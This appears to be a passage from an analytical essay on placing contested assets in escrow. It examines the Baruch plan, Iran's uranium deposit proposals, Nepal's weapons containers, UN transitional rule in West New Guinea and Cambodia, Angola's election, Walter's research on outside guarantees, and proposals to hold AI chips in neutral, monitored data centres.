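Acheson doubted that the change was useful, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in a body where the United States could usually count on a majority. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. All countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons. Within three months of its taking effect, they would destroy existing weapons, which only the United States had. International controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

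So each government wanted the other to make its deposit first. Two claimants with tokens can avoid this problem by sending them to a holder at the same time. But a geological survey of the Soviet Union would take years, while the United States could dismantle its few bombs in weeks, and neither deposit would have been very useful as security for the other.

In December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go into effect without Soviet agreement, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing it. When the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, no country had deposited anything in trust.

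The original version would probably have failed too, although Baruch often gets the blame and the demand about the veto gave the Soviet government an easy reason to refuse. Both versions left the American bombs in place during the transition, and Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, before anyone had written either plan.

### Iran's uranium in Turkey

The second case came closer to an escrow in the ordinary sense. Reactors and bombs mostly use enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. Low-enriched uranium for power stations usually contains 3% to 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%. By 2009 Iran had enough low-enriched uranium to make a bomb if it enriched the material further. It also had a research reactor in Tehran that produced medical isotopes. The reactor needed fuel enriched to about 20% and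 was running out of it.

In October 2009 the United States, Russia, France and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear programs, offered Iran a swap. Iran would send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Russia in one shipment and later receive reactor fuel in return. Crail, in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran*, reports that Iran refused because it wanted "100 percent guarantees" of getting the fuel. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested keeping the uranium in escrow in Turkey until the fuel arrived. In April 2010 President Obama endorsed the idea in a letter to Brazil's President Lula, who was working with Turkey's prime minister to revive the talks.

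On 17 May Iran agreed to the terms set out in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010), usually called the Tehran Declaration. Once the other powers had committed to the deal, Iran would deposit the 1,200 kg in Turkey within a month, and those powers would deliver 120 kg of reactor fuel within a year. The uranium would remain Iranian property, and both Iran and the IAEA could station observers to monitor it. If the terms of the Declaration were "not respected," Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request.

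Turkey was a good choice of holder because it had no uranium enrichment plants, so it could not have turned the deposit into a bomb, and because observers could easily have checked that the containers were still there. The deal ran into trouble over the terms of return and the uranium that Iran would keep.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Proposed LEU deal* (2010) criticised the return clause on the day of the announcement. The clause let Iran alone decide whether to recall the uranium, and did not define a violation. France's fuel manufacturer had said it needed two years to make the fuel, but the Declaration allowed only one, so Iran could have taken its uranium back after a year without breaking any promise. A house buyer with a similar right could reclaim the purchase money by declaring the seller late. The Declaration also did not specify what would happen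 to the uranium in Turkey if the fuel did arrive.

Better drafting could have fixed all this, for example by letting the IAEA decide whether the fuel had arrived and by allowing two years. The stock Iran kept was a harder problem, because Iran's stock had grown while the quantity in the deal stayed the same. The following comparison uses the Institute's estimates.

| | October 2009 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
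| Iran's low-enriched uranium | about 1,500 kg | about 2,300 kg |
| Deposit | 1,200 kg | 1,200 kg |
| Share deposited | 80% | 52% |
| Uranium left in Iran | about 300 kg | about 1,100 kg |

After further enrichment, 1,200 kg is roughly enough for one bomb. The original deal would have left Iran well short of that amount, while the later deal would have left it very close. Iran would have had to deposit about 2,000 kg to keep as little as under the original deal. It was also still enriching uranium. Its stock had grown by about 800 kg in seven months, and at that rate it would have replaced the 1,200 kg deposit in less than eleven months, before the fuel was due.

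Iran had begun enriching some uranium to 20% in February 2010, and its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, had said this would stop if other countries supplied the fuel. On the day of the Declaration, Salehi said the enrichment would continue. Crail calls this a main reason for the American objections. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, also argued that Iran had signed only because the Security Council was about to consider new sanctions. France and Britain objected to the size of the remaining stock, while Russia welcomed the Declaration on condition that Iran carried it out.

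Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, complained that nobody had told the mediators that the deal depended on Iran ending its enrichment to 20%. American officials replied that they had raised the subject, and that Obama's letter did not state their full position. Amorim's complaint had some merit, because Iran had accepted the quantity and the escrow that Obama asked for in the letter. But the Americans were right that the deposit had lost most of its value. The Security Council adopted the sanctions on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against, and the uranium never went to Turkey.

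Iran later shipped a much larger quantity, about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, to Russia under its 2015 agreement with six powers, and received natural uranium in return. This was an exchange rather than an escrow, because Russia did not have to return the enriched uranium. Iran kept its scientists and thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and the following year Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits.

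### Dilution instead of a deposit

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to an IAEA estimate quoted in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Israel and the United States then bombed its main nuclear sites, and inspectors have been unable to verify how much of the uranium survived or where it is. Any deposit would therefore be hard to check. The IAEA counts about 42 kg at this level as enough for one bomb after further enrichment. If Iran handed over 400 kg and said the bombing had destroyed the rest, the holder could not tell whether Iran had kept nearly enough for a bomb.

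A new war between the same countries began on 28 February 2026, and on 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end it. Under the uranium clause, quoted in Krauss (2026), *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, the two governments would agree on how to deal with the stockpile, "with the minimum methodology to be downblending on site" under IAEA supervision. The Iranian text, summarised in China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026), also makes dilution on site the minimum.

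Downblending means mixing enriched uranium with uranium that contains less uranium-235. Iran could mix its 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium with natural uranium to make about 8,800 kg at 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 agreement. This avoids most of the problems of escrow. Iran would still own the material, no foreign holder could refuse to return it, and Iran would need time and working centrifuges to enrich it again. Dilution suits this dispute because the United States wants Iran not to have the 60% uranium and has little need of it itself. It would be useless if two rivals both wanted the enriched uranium, because it destroys what they want.

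Someone still has to find the uranium before it can be diluted. Krauss reports that Iran refused to let inspectors visit the bombed sites where most of it is probably buried. The memorandum soon broke down over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. American strikes resumed on 7 July, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026), and each side accused the other of breaking the agreement first. The sixty days allowed for a final deal ran out on 17 August. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that neither side announced an extension.

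The idea of a deposit abroad returned in late October, when The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026) described a draft that would move the uranium to an agreed third country. But on 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" and had told Russia so. The talks had stalled by 21 November. According to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to discuss the uranium but not to send it abroad.

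Araghchi also asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed. This is the commitment problem from the depositor's side. Iran cannot easily get the uranium back once it has gone, whereas the United States can break a promise not to attack. In 2010 Iran had asked for a right of recall to protect itself, which made the deposit nearly worthless to the Americans. Iran also had more to fall back on then, because about 1,100 kg of low-enriched uranium was to stay in the country and its enrichment plants were intact. After two rounds of bombing, the buried material may be the most valuable part of the program it has left.

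### The containers in Nepal

In Nepal, both the government and the Maoist rebels deposited weapons. They ended a ten-year civil war with a peace accord on 21 November 2006, and a separate agreement soon afterward set out how the United Nations would monitor both armies. The country was to elect an assembly that would write a new constitution and decide the future of the monarchy. The Maoists would not surrender their weapons before the election, and the other parties did not want to campaign against an armed opponent.

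Under the agreements, Maoist fighters moved into camps and stored their weapons in locked containers. Each container had a single lock, and the Maoists kept the key. The United Nations fitted a siren and a recording device so that its monitors would know if anyone opened a container, and the monitors could inspect the weapons with Maoists present. The Security Council authorised up to 186 monitors, all unarmed, who could have publicly reported fighters taking back their guns but could not have stopped them.

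This arrangement is the reverse of a lock on a nuclear weapon, where the soldiers have the weapon and someone else controls the code. The United Nations posed no danger as the holder, since it never had the weapons in its power. The Maoists also avoided what would have looked like a surrender.

The United Nations registered 3,475 Maoist weapons. The army had to store a matching number under similar terms, again keeping the key, and put about 2,850 into containers in Kathmandu. The difference seems to have been mostly home-made Maoist weapons and guns that camp guards kept. The deposits affected the two sides very differently, although the matching numbers made them look fair. The army had more than 90,000 soldiers and stored only about one weapon for every thirty of them, whereas the Maoists stored most of what they had declared. An agreement to keep most of the army in its barracks restrained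 it far more than the containers did.

Nobody could be sure that the Maoists had declared all their weapons. The United Nations verified 19,602 people as Maoist fighters, more than five for each registered weapon, and many Nepalis suspected that the Maoists had hidden the rest of their guns. But in a video that emerged in 2009, the Maoist leader, Prachanda, told fighters that they had numbered only 7,000 to 8,000 and had exaggerated their strength to the monitors. If so, there were only about two fighters per weapon, and the weapons count was less suspicious. The Maoists had a reason to exaggerate, because fighters in the camps received allowances and gave the party more weight in negotiations over the future army.

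The Maoists won the most seats in the election of April 2008. The assembly abolished the monarchy the next month, and in August Prachanda became prime minister. Because the Maoists had won, the election did not test whether storing their weapons in containers would have restrained them after a defeat. Prachanda's resignation in May 2009, in a dispute over dismissing the head of the army, was a better test. The Maoists were out of government for well over a year, with their weapons still a short walk from their fighters, and did not return to war. But they were still the largest party in the assembly and could reasonably expect to govern again.

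The United Nations mission left in January 2011, before the parties had agreed on what to do with the fighters. That September, when a Maoist was prime minister, the Maoists gave the keys to a committee of the main parties. In April 2012 the army took over the camps and the weapons. Only about 1,400 former fighters joined the army, and most of the others took cash payments and went home.

### How long a deposit takes to undo

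Uranium, plants and rifles are easy to count and store, but the depositor keeps its bomb designers, centrifuge engineers and trained fighters, along with anything it never declared. Storing weapons or their materials therefore does more to delay a depositor that wants to fight than to disarm it. The length of the delay varied greatly among the three arrangements.

| Arrangement | How a depositor could undo it | Approximate time |
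|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Seize the plants on its territory and make bombs | A year or more |
| Iranian uranium in Turkey | Enrich as much again at home | Less than eleven months |
| Maoist weapons in containers | Unlock the containers | Under an hour |

Of the three deposits, only the one that was easiest to undo was ever made, and the peace in Nepal held, so the delay can't be what kept it. The alarm probably helped by making it harder for either side to prepare an attack in secret, but both sides also expected to gain more from politics than from another war. Outside support matters in many civil wars, and it is hard to separate the containers' effect from that of the foreign governments and monitors who backed the settlement.

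Depositors may be more willing to store what they can quickly get back. Iran is an exception, since it shipped 11 tonnes of uranium to Russia in 2015 and gave it up for good. But Iran received sanctions relief in return and kept the means to enrich more uranium.

When a draw decides who gets power, the deposit has to stay secure until the winner is strong enough to resist the loser. A delay of ten months might be enough if the winner can take over in one month and the loser has no undeclared stock. A delay of under an hour would be too short for any handover that involves moving soldiers.

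## Has control of a territory or a government been put in trust?

Whoever holds a territory in trust has to go there and govern it until the release, whereas weapons can simply be stored in a container. The United Nations governed West New Guinea in this way in 1962, and thirty years later it tried to control part of the government of Cambodia until an election. Angola also used an election to choose who would govern, but nobody held anything in trust for the winner.

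### Seven months in West New Guinea

When Indonesia became independent in 1949, the Netherlands kept the western half of New Guinea. Indonesia claimed it as part of the former Dutch East Indies, while the Dutch said that the Papuans who lived there were not Indonesians and should decide their own future. In September 1961 the Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, proposed that a UN administration take over and organise a plebiscite. This would have been close to an escrow, since the UN would have kept the territory until the Papuans had voted. The Dutch gave up the plan that November, after a compromise resolution recognising the Papuans' right to choose won 53 votes to 41 in the General Assembly, short of the two thirds it needed (Saltford 2000, *UNTEA and UNRWI*).

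Indonesia landed paratroops in 1962, and the United States, which feared pushing Indonesia toward Communism, sponsored talks. The resulting *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the Republic of Indonesia* (1962) required the Dutch to transfer the territory to a UN authority, which could pass it to Indonesia from 1 May 1963. The recipient was fixed in advance, so there was no draw. The UN's role was to keep the two armies apart and spare the Dutch from surrendering the territory directly to Indonesia.

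The terms limited what either side could do in the meantime. The administrator, an Iranian diplomat, had to be acceptable to both governments, and officials from other countries would replace the 18 most senior Dutch ones. The two governments shared the costs equally. According to the United Nations' *Historical background*, 1,500 Pakistani soldiers provided security, and Indonesia needed the administrator's consent to have more than 1,500 troops in the territory. Dutch forces had left by mid-November 1962, and the UN handed over the territory on the first permitted day.

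By then the UN administration had already lost much of its control. To smooth the transfer, it had appointed Indonesians to the second-highest post in every department by the end of March, and by late April there were 1,564 Indonesian officials and 11 Dutch ones. Saltford found that the UN had banned a Papuan nationalist march in December 1962 after Indonesia warned that its troops might react violently. Senior UN officials concluded that they could not keep up even the appearance of authority beyond 1 May. The UN had publicly cited Papuan petitions for an early transfer, but its officials privately thought that Indonesia had orchestrated them.

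### A vote that came after the handover

The agreement also required Indonesia to let the Papuans choose, before the end of 1969, whether to remain part of the country. All adults were eligible to take part, "in accordance with international practice," and Indonesia had to guarantee free speech and assembly. UN experts were supposed to stay behind to help prepare for the choice. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General regarding the act of self-determination in West Irian* (1969) records that the Secretary-General, U Thant, sent Indonesia the experts' names in May and July 1963 but never got a favourable reply. In January 1965 Indonesia stopped cooperating with the UN, and the experts never went.

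U Thant's representative, the Bolivian diplomat Fernando Ortiz Sanz, finally arrived in August 1968 with part of a team that grew to only 16 people. He suggested a mixed method, with direct voting in the towns, but Indonesia refused and had enlarged councils with a total of 1,026 members decide instead. In *Indonesia's 1969 Takeover of West Papua Not by "Free Choice"*, Simpson (2004) puts the number who voted at 1,022, out of a population of about 800,000, and reports that Indonesia had between 6,000 and 10,000 troops in the territory. The American ambassador thought that possibly 85% to 90% of Papuans sympathised with the independence movement. Between 14 July and 2 August 1969, every council unanimously chose Indonesia.

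Ortiz Sanz expressed a reservation about civil rights but concluded that an act of free choice had taken place "in accordance with Indonesian practice," although the agreement had promised international practice. In the General Assembly debate, one delegation expressed "grave concern" about the methods and noted that Ortiz Sanz could not bring as large a team as he wanted. Ghana's proposal to give the Papuans another chance by the end of 1975 lost by 60 votes to 15, with 39 abstentions. The Assembly then took note of the result by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions.

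The Papuans had nobody to enforce the condition for them. They had not signed the agreement, and the UN had nothing left to withhold from Indonesia. The Dutch had restored diplomatic relations with Indonesia before the handover, and by 1969 the United States regarded Indonesia's president, Suharto, as a useful anti-Communist. Saltford concludes that the UN Secretariat mainly wanted Indonesian rule confirmed with as little controversy as possible. British officials admitted in a private briefing that the consultation had not allowed a genuinely free choice, and told Britain's delegates to stay out of the debate.

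The Indonesian government blamed the lack of a direct vote on the territory's rugged terrain, poor communications and low level of development. That is a weak excuse for denying a direct vote even in the towns. Voters in the other half of New Guinea, which Australia administered, had directly elected 44 of the 64 members of a House of Assembly in 1964.

Some scholars defend the settlement because it prevented a war. It did work between the two governments, in that the Dutch left, Indonesia got the territory, and they stopped fighting. But any condition that a recipient must meet after delivery is only a promise unless somebody can still penalise the recipient for breaking it. Luns's original sequence, with the vote before the transfer, would have avoided that problem. However, Indonesia might well have rejected it, and 1,500 Pakistani soldiers could not have stopped an invasion.

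### Five ministries in Cambodia

Four armed factions signed the Paris Agreements on Cambodia in October 1991. The strongest was the government that Vietnam had installed in 1979, led by Hun Sen. It had been fighting a royalist movement called FUNCINPEC, a smaller non-communist group, and the Khmer Rouge, whose rule before 1979 had killed well over a million people. The UN was to disarm most of the factions' troops and hold an election for an assembly that would write a constitution.

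The UN left Hun Sen's government in place but was to control five fields in which officials could influence the election: foreign affairs, defence, finance, public security and information. According to the United Nations, its special representative, Yasushi Akashi, could issue binding orders to government offices, place UN staff inside them with unrestricted access, and remove or reassign officials. On paper, this resembled a use lock, with officials still in their posts but unable to act against the UN's wishes. Peace Accords Matrix's *UN Transitional Authority* reports that control of the five ministries was to begin on 1 July 1992, almost eleven months before the vote.

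Cambodian officials could quietly ignore the UN's orders. SIPRI's *Cambodia*, a study from a Swedish peace research institute, shows how few people the UN had to prevent this. The UN plan provided 224 specialists in administration and human rights, with 84 international support staff, for a country with 21 provincial and municipal centres and about 200 districts. The officers who were to monitor some 50,000 local police were not all in place until October 1992. Hun Sen's officials could make decisions through the ruling party or the provincial governors, where few foreigners could monitor them, and Akashi, the head of the UN mission, seldom used his power to dismiss officials. The Khmer Rouge kept the UN out of their areas altogether.

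Disarmament went even worse. The UN had planned to collect the weapons of 450,000 regular and irregular troops, a figure the factions had greatly inflated, and to demobilise 70% of them. When disarmament began on 13 June 1992, only four of the UN's twelve battalions were fully deployed. The Khmer Rouge refused to disarm until the UN had verified that all Vietnamese troops were gone and had taken full control of Hun Sen's government. Later they wanted that government dissolved. They may have been looking for excuses, but they were right that the UN did not control the government. The other factions sent about 55,000 soldiers to the UN's camps, but the process stopped because none of them wanted to disarm while the Khmer Rouge kept their weapons.

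The UN held the election in May 1993 despite a Khmer Rouge boycott. Nearly 90% of registered voters took part. FUNCINPEC won 45% of the vote and 58 of the 120 seats, and Hun Sen's Cambodian People's Party won 38% and 51 seats. The new constitution needed a two-thirds majority, or 80 votes, so Hun Sen's party could have blocked it legally.

Hun Sen's party still had most of the army, the police and the provincial administrations. Its leaders alleged fraud and refused to accept the election result. In June a prince and a general from the party declared that several eastern provinces were seceding, and UN staff there had to flee. Historians disagree about how far Hun Sen was behind this. The secession collapsed within days, but by then the royalist leader, Prince Ranariddh, had agreed to share power. Ranariddh became first prime minister and Hun Sen second, and their parties divided the ministries.

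The UN mission left later that year. In July 1997 Hun Sen's forces defeated Ranariddh's in Phnom Penh and Ranariddh went into exile. The Cambodian People's Party has been in government ever since. Hun Sen argued that Ranariddh had been importing weapons and courting Khmer Rouge defectors, and both men had been building up forces. But Ranariddh never received the means to govern after winning the election, so his victory did little more than strengthen his claim in the bargaining.

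The UN mission did achieve other things. More than 300,000 refugees came home, and the Khmer Rouge, cut off from their former allies, fell apart by the end of the decade. The mission failed in the part of its work that most resembled escrow, because it never held the things that determined whether the loser had to comply.

### An election with two armies in Angola

Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA had been at war since independence in 1975. In May 1991 they agreed to assemble and demobilise their forces, form a joint army of 50,000, and hold an election. The winner would take the presidency, and the agreement guaranteed the loser nothing. The UN sent about 350 unarmed military observers and 126 police observers to a country more than twice the size of France. They could monitor the agreement but had no power to enforce it.

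Both armies formally dissolved themselves on 27 September 1992, two days before voting began, but the joint army had fewer than 10,000 soldiers. Estimates of how many troops had demobilised vary, but the government had released a much larger share of its soldiers than UNITA, which kept most of its fighters together and near their weapons. The government had moved some of its men into a new paramilitary police force.

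President José Eduardo dos Santos won 49.6% of the vote and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, won 40.1%. Because no candidate won a majority, the law required a second round, which never took place. Savimbi had expected to win and claimed fraud. UNITA's generals left the joint army within a week of the vote, and its troops began seizing towns. On 17 October the UN declared the election generally free and fair. At the end of the month, fighting in the capital killed more than a thousand people, including senior UNITA negotiators. By early 1993 UNITA controlled most of the country. The war continued, with interruptions, until Savimbi's death in 2002.

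This arrangement was very dangerous under the earlier compliance condition for the loser of a draw. Demobilisation takes soldiers from both sides and, unlike an escrow, gives them to neither, so it can leave the winner weaker than the loser. Suppose two armies start out equal, and the eventual winner demobilises half of its soldiers while the loser demobilises a quarter. The loser then has 0.75 of its original strength against the winner's 0.5. With *m* at 1, its chance of winning a war is 0.6, up from 0.5 before either side disarmed.

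It may also have mattered that Angola used an election rather than a random draw. The loser of an election can more easily believe, or pretend to believe, that the other side cheated, because nobody can watch every ballot box in a country the way two rivals can watch a coin land. But an election gives the winner a claim that the public and foreign governments are more likely to respect.

Walter (1997) reports in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that when the two sides met again in 1993, UNITA refused to start demobilising until 12,000 UN peacekeepers were in place. The UN meanwhile took more precautions in Mozambique, sending more than 6,000 troops and agreeing to postpone the election by a year, until October 1994. By then, most of the soldiers on both sides had demobilised. The rebel movement there, Renamo, lost the election and accepted the result. But Renamo no longer had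 South African backing, whereas UNITA could pay for a war with diamonds, so demobilising before the election may not explain the whole difference.

### Do outside guarantees work?

A guarantor promises to protect both sides while they carry out a peace agreement. It brings its own forces rather than taking control of theirs, as an escrow holder would. Walter argues that civil wars need such guarantors more than wars between states do. Two states can keep their armies after making peace, but the sides in a civil war must eventually merge or disband theirs. Each then faces a period in which it could neither punish a violation nor survive an attack, and even a small risk of destruction may seem too high.

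To test this, Walter examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. A settlement counted as a success if it kept the peace for at least five years. A guarantee could be as weak as a public promise to intervene or as strong as the deployment of at least 10,000 soldiers.

| | Successful settlement | Outright victory for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Serious negotiations, with a guarantee | 6 | 0 |
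| Serious negotiations, no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious negotiations | 0 | 24 |

The two settlements without guarantees were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter explains both by the parties' weak armies, which left neither side able to launch a surprise attack after the agreement.

Walter also found no link between how easily the parties could divide the stake and whether they settled. They settled in two of the ten wars where partition would have been easy, and in four of the 23 where it would have been impossible. This fits Powell's argument that indivisibility matters less than commitment. In the talks on Zimbabwe's independence, Robert Mugabe said his side would rather control the army and give its opponent, Ian Smith, every seat in parliament than have a majority while Smith kept the army.

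Guarantors could do less when the agreement itself gave each side more protection. Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie backed the 1972 settlement in Sudan with little more than a personal promise, but the agreement gave southerners a regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, where the agreement provided little beyond a four-member cabinet, 14,000 American troops served as the guarantee.

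With only 17 negotiations, a few doubtful cases could change the result. If guarantees made no difference and the eight successes were distributed at random, the chance that all six guaranteed settlements would succeed is about one in 440. But Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, while most historians date the country's civil war from 1975 to 1990. If that case is a failure, the chance of a result at least as favourable to guarantees rises to about one in 57, which is still fairly strong evidence. The five-year test is also generous, since Sudan counts as a success although war returned in 1983. The rate of settlement depends on which wars are included. It was 20% in the 1997 study, but Walter later put it at 29% using a list of more violent wars that ran to 1992.

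A more serious problem is that outsiders choose which agreements to guarantee. If they prefer those that would have held anyway, guarantees would look effective even if they did nothing. This selection could affect Walter's data. When Ugandan factions made peace in 1985, Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force. In Chad in 1979, a promised African force did not arrive on time. Walter counts both wars as having had no guarantee, but the outsiders may have stayed away because they saw the agreement failing.

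Walter tried to rule this out in two ways. The link remained strong among the 17 wars with serious negotiations, so guarantors appearing only once talks have begun cannot fully explain it. Walter also read the individual cases and found that the parties had often settled their political differences and then stalled over security, which is good evidence that they wanted guarantees. But neither test can show that the guarantors did not pick the more promising talks. Twenty years later, Dwyer noted in *Window for Peace* (2017) that nobody had systematically studied how guarantees come about.

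Research on peacekeeping has made more progress with the selection problem. In 2008 Virginia Page Fortna published a study of civil wars that stopped in the 1990s, which found that peacekeepers usually went where peace was hardest to keep. After allowing for this, she found that their presence reduced the risk of renewed war by more than half. Also in 2008, Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti matched wars in which the UN had intervened with similar wars in which it had not. They found that UN missions made peace last longer once the fighting had stopped, but they found no sign that missions sent during a war ended it sooner.

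If peacekeepers go to harder cases, a simple comparison makes them look less useful than they are. The worry about Walter's guarantors is the opposite, that they chose easy cases and look more useful than they are. Guarantors and peacekeepers may well go to different kinds of cases. A government that promises to fight whoever breaks an agreement has good reason to avoid agreements that look likely to break, while the UN often sends lightly armed peacekeepers because nobody else will go. The peacekeeping studies therefore cannot show whether Walter's guarantors chose easy cases, though they make it more plausible that outside protection has a real effect.

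There is also evidence against Walter's advice that peacekeepers help only if they are backed by a promise of force. Fortna found that unarmed or lightly armed missions with the parties' consent worked about as well as those with a mandate to use force, and the monitors of Nepal's weapons containers were unarmed. Angola's observers were also unarmed, but war resumed there, so the outcome must depend heavily on what else the agreement gives the loser.

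Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, gives this more weight. It argues that the sides carry out a settlement when they have both outside protection during demobilisation and guaranteed shares of power in the first postwar government. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie found in 2003 that, among 38 civil wars ended by negotiated settlement, peace tended to last longer when the sides agreed to share more areas of power, such as political office, the army, territory and the economy. Selection is a problem here too, because enemies who already trust each other a little may agree to share more. Guaranteeing the loser a share also defeats the purpose of the draw, which was to give the winner the whole of an indivisible stake.

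### Why territory is easier to hold than an army

The UN gave up West New Guinea on schedule, and it had no realistic way to keep it. While governing the territory, the UN controlled a police force and a corps of about 350 Papuan soldiers, and the Dutch and Indonesians had to pay the running costs. Indonesia's main forces were elsewhere and had never been put under UN control.

A holder can usually administer a territory without becoming stronger than the parties, as long as the territory does not contain much of their military or industrial strength. But for the same reason, depositing it does little to weaken the losing party. Indonesia still had all its forces, so it could threaten the UN during the seven months of UN administration and ignore the agreement afterward. The arrangement lasted as long as it did because Indonesia was going to receive the territory anyway.

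A government combines the two. Foreigners could probably run a finance ministry for a year without becoming dangerous, since the money would still belong to the country and everyone could see where it went. A defence ministry is as hard to hold safely as the army it commands. In Cambodia the UN got some control over spending and almost none over the soldiers. Its lack of control over the soldiers made it a safe holder but also left it unable to deliver the government to FUNCINPEC.

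Guarantors with forces of their own can protect the winner better, but they may be harder to remove. Walter thinks a guarantor needs some interest of its own in the country, or it will not stay and fight when the agreement is in danger. Syria had such an interest in Lebanon. It sent about 30,000 troops there in 1976, and they did not leave until 2005. Britain had enough of a stake in Zimbabwe, its former colony, to send some 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers for the transition of 1979 and 1980. But it was glad to give up the colony, and it took the soldiers home soon after the election.

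## Can computing power be held in escrow?

AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, might be easier to deposit in escrow than a ministry. Officials in Cambodia could quietly ignore the holder's orders, but whoever controls a chip can decide what it runs. Control of chips is also valuable, because even a laboratory with a brilliant team can't train a leading model or run one for many users without them.

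An owner who ships a chip abroad keeps no copy of it, and an inspector can count the chips that arrive. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why governments find computing power easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. And engineers can count the operations used to train a model, which gives a rough measure of what the model can do. Chip production is also concentrated. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made advanced processors, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the business.

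In 2026 these advantages still hold for the largest data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, judges that a site with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s (a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia) is hard to hide. Smaller stocks are much easier to hide. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. A government could therefore divide a secret stock among many small sites. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the methods are improving quickly. Electricity use can reveal a big computing site, but by itself it can't show whether the machines are training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari also warns that chip controls depend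 on there being few manufacturers, which may not last.

Chips in a sealed warehouse would lose value, as a research lead does, because newer chips and better algorithms would soon overtake them. Rivals would therefore want to keep using their chips until the draw. They could do this by moving the chips abroad and using them remotely, or by leaving them at home under a use lock.

### Chips in another country

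Under the draft treaty, some owners of small stocks would have to move their chips into larger, monitored data centres and then use them over a network, as cloud computing customers already do. Two rivals could choose a data centre in a country that neither controls. Until the draw, A and B would each send work to their own chips. Afterward, the operator would cancel the loser's access and assign both sets of chips to the winner.

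Computing power could be delivered much faster than an army, because an operator can reassign chips within minutes, though the winner would then have to load its own models and data. This speed would nearly remove the dangerous period when the winner is waiting for its prize.

Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). A neutral institution would run the data centre, preferably in a neutral country, and both sides would inspect the hardware and guard the site together. Normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. The centre would mainly be used to check compliance with AI agreements, because it could test one country's models without revealing them to the other. But they also consider using such centres for ordinary AI development. A government that broke the agreement would then lose the chips it had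 placed there, which would give it a reason to stay in the agreement.

Harack and colleagues accept that the host could still seize the building. They compare it to an embassy, which a foreign state may guard but cannot hold against the host's army. To protect its secrets, each side might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy the computers without the other's consent. Wiping them would keep the models from a host that seized the building, and destroying them would also deny it working chips.

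Harack and colleagues also argue that a neutral data centre would give its host little if any diplomatic or military power, especially if several countries each had one. That is convincing for a small centre that only checks compliance, but doubtful for one that holds most of two great powers' AI chips. With deposits of 0.6 each, as in the earlier illustration, the host would have more computing power on its territory than the two rivals had left between them. It would still need engineers and models to use the chips well, but it could hire engineers and download published models.

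Giving the loser the right to destroy the computers is also dangerous. A crude calculation that treats chips as forces shows the problem. Deposits of 0.6 leave the loser with 0.4 and the winner with 1.6, which is just enough to deter the loser from fighting. If the loser can destroy the chips it deposited, the winner is left with 1, and the loser's chance of winning rises from 0.20 to 0.29, so it fights. If the loser can destroy everything in the centre, the two sides are equal. The loser's right to destroy must therefore end at the draw, but the winner should keep its own as protection against the host.

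A loser can also attack the centre from outside. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, the day after the latest war with Iran began. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted the power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

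A data centre may stop working if an attacker destroys its transformers, generators or cooling, even if the chips are undamaged. Brookings thinks that underground construction and air defences would help but might not stop a long campaign with cheap drones. It also points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. This may be a worse problem for an escrow than seizure, because even if the rivals choose a trustworthy host, the loser could still attack the site with drones.

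Brookings is more concerned about slower kinds of pressure than about a host seizing a frontier data centre, and gives no example of that happening. A host's laws may let it compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. Because moving a data centre is expensive, the host could also threaten to interfere with it during a diplomatic dispute. The May 2025 American agreements to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia raise both concerns. They would put valuable chips under another government's physical control, but they are not escrows, because they have no rival depositor and no condition for release.

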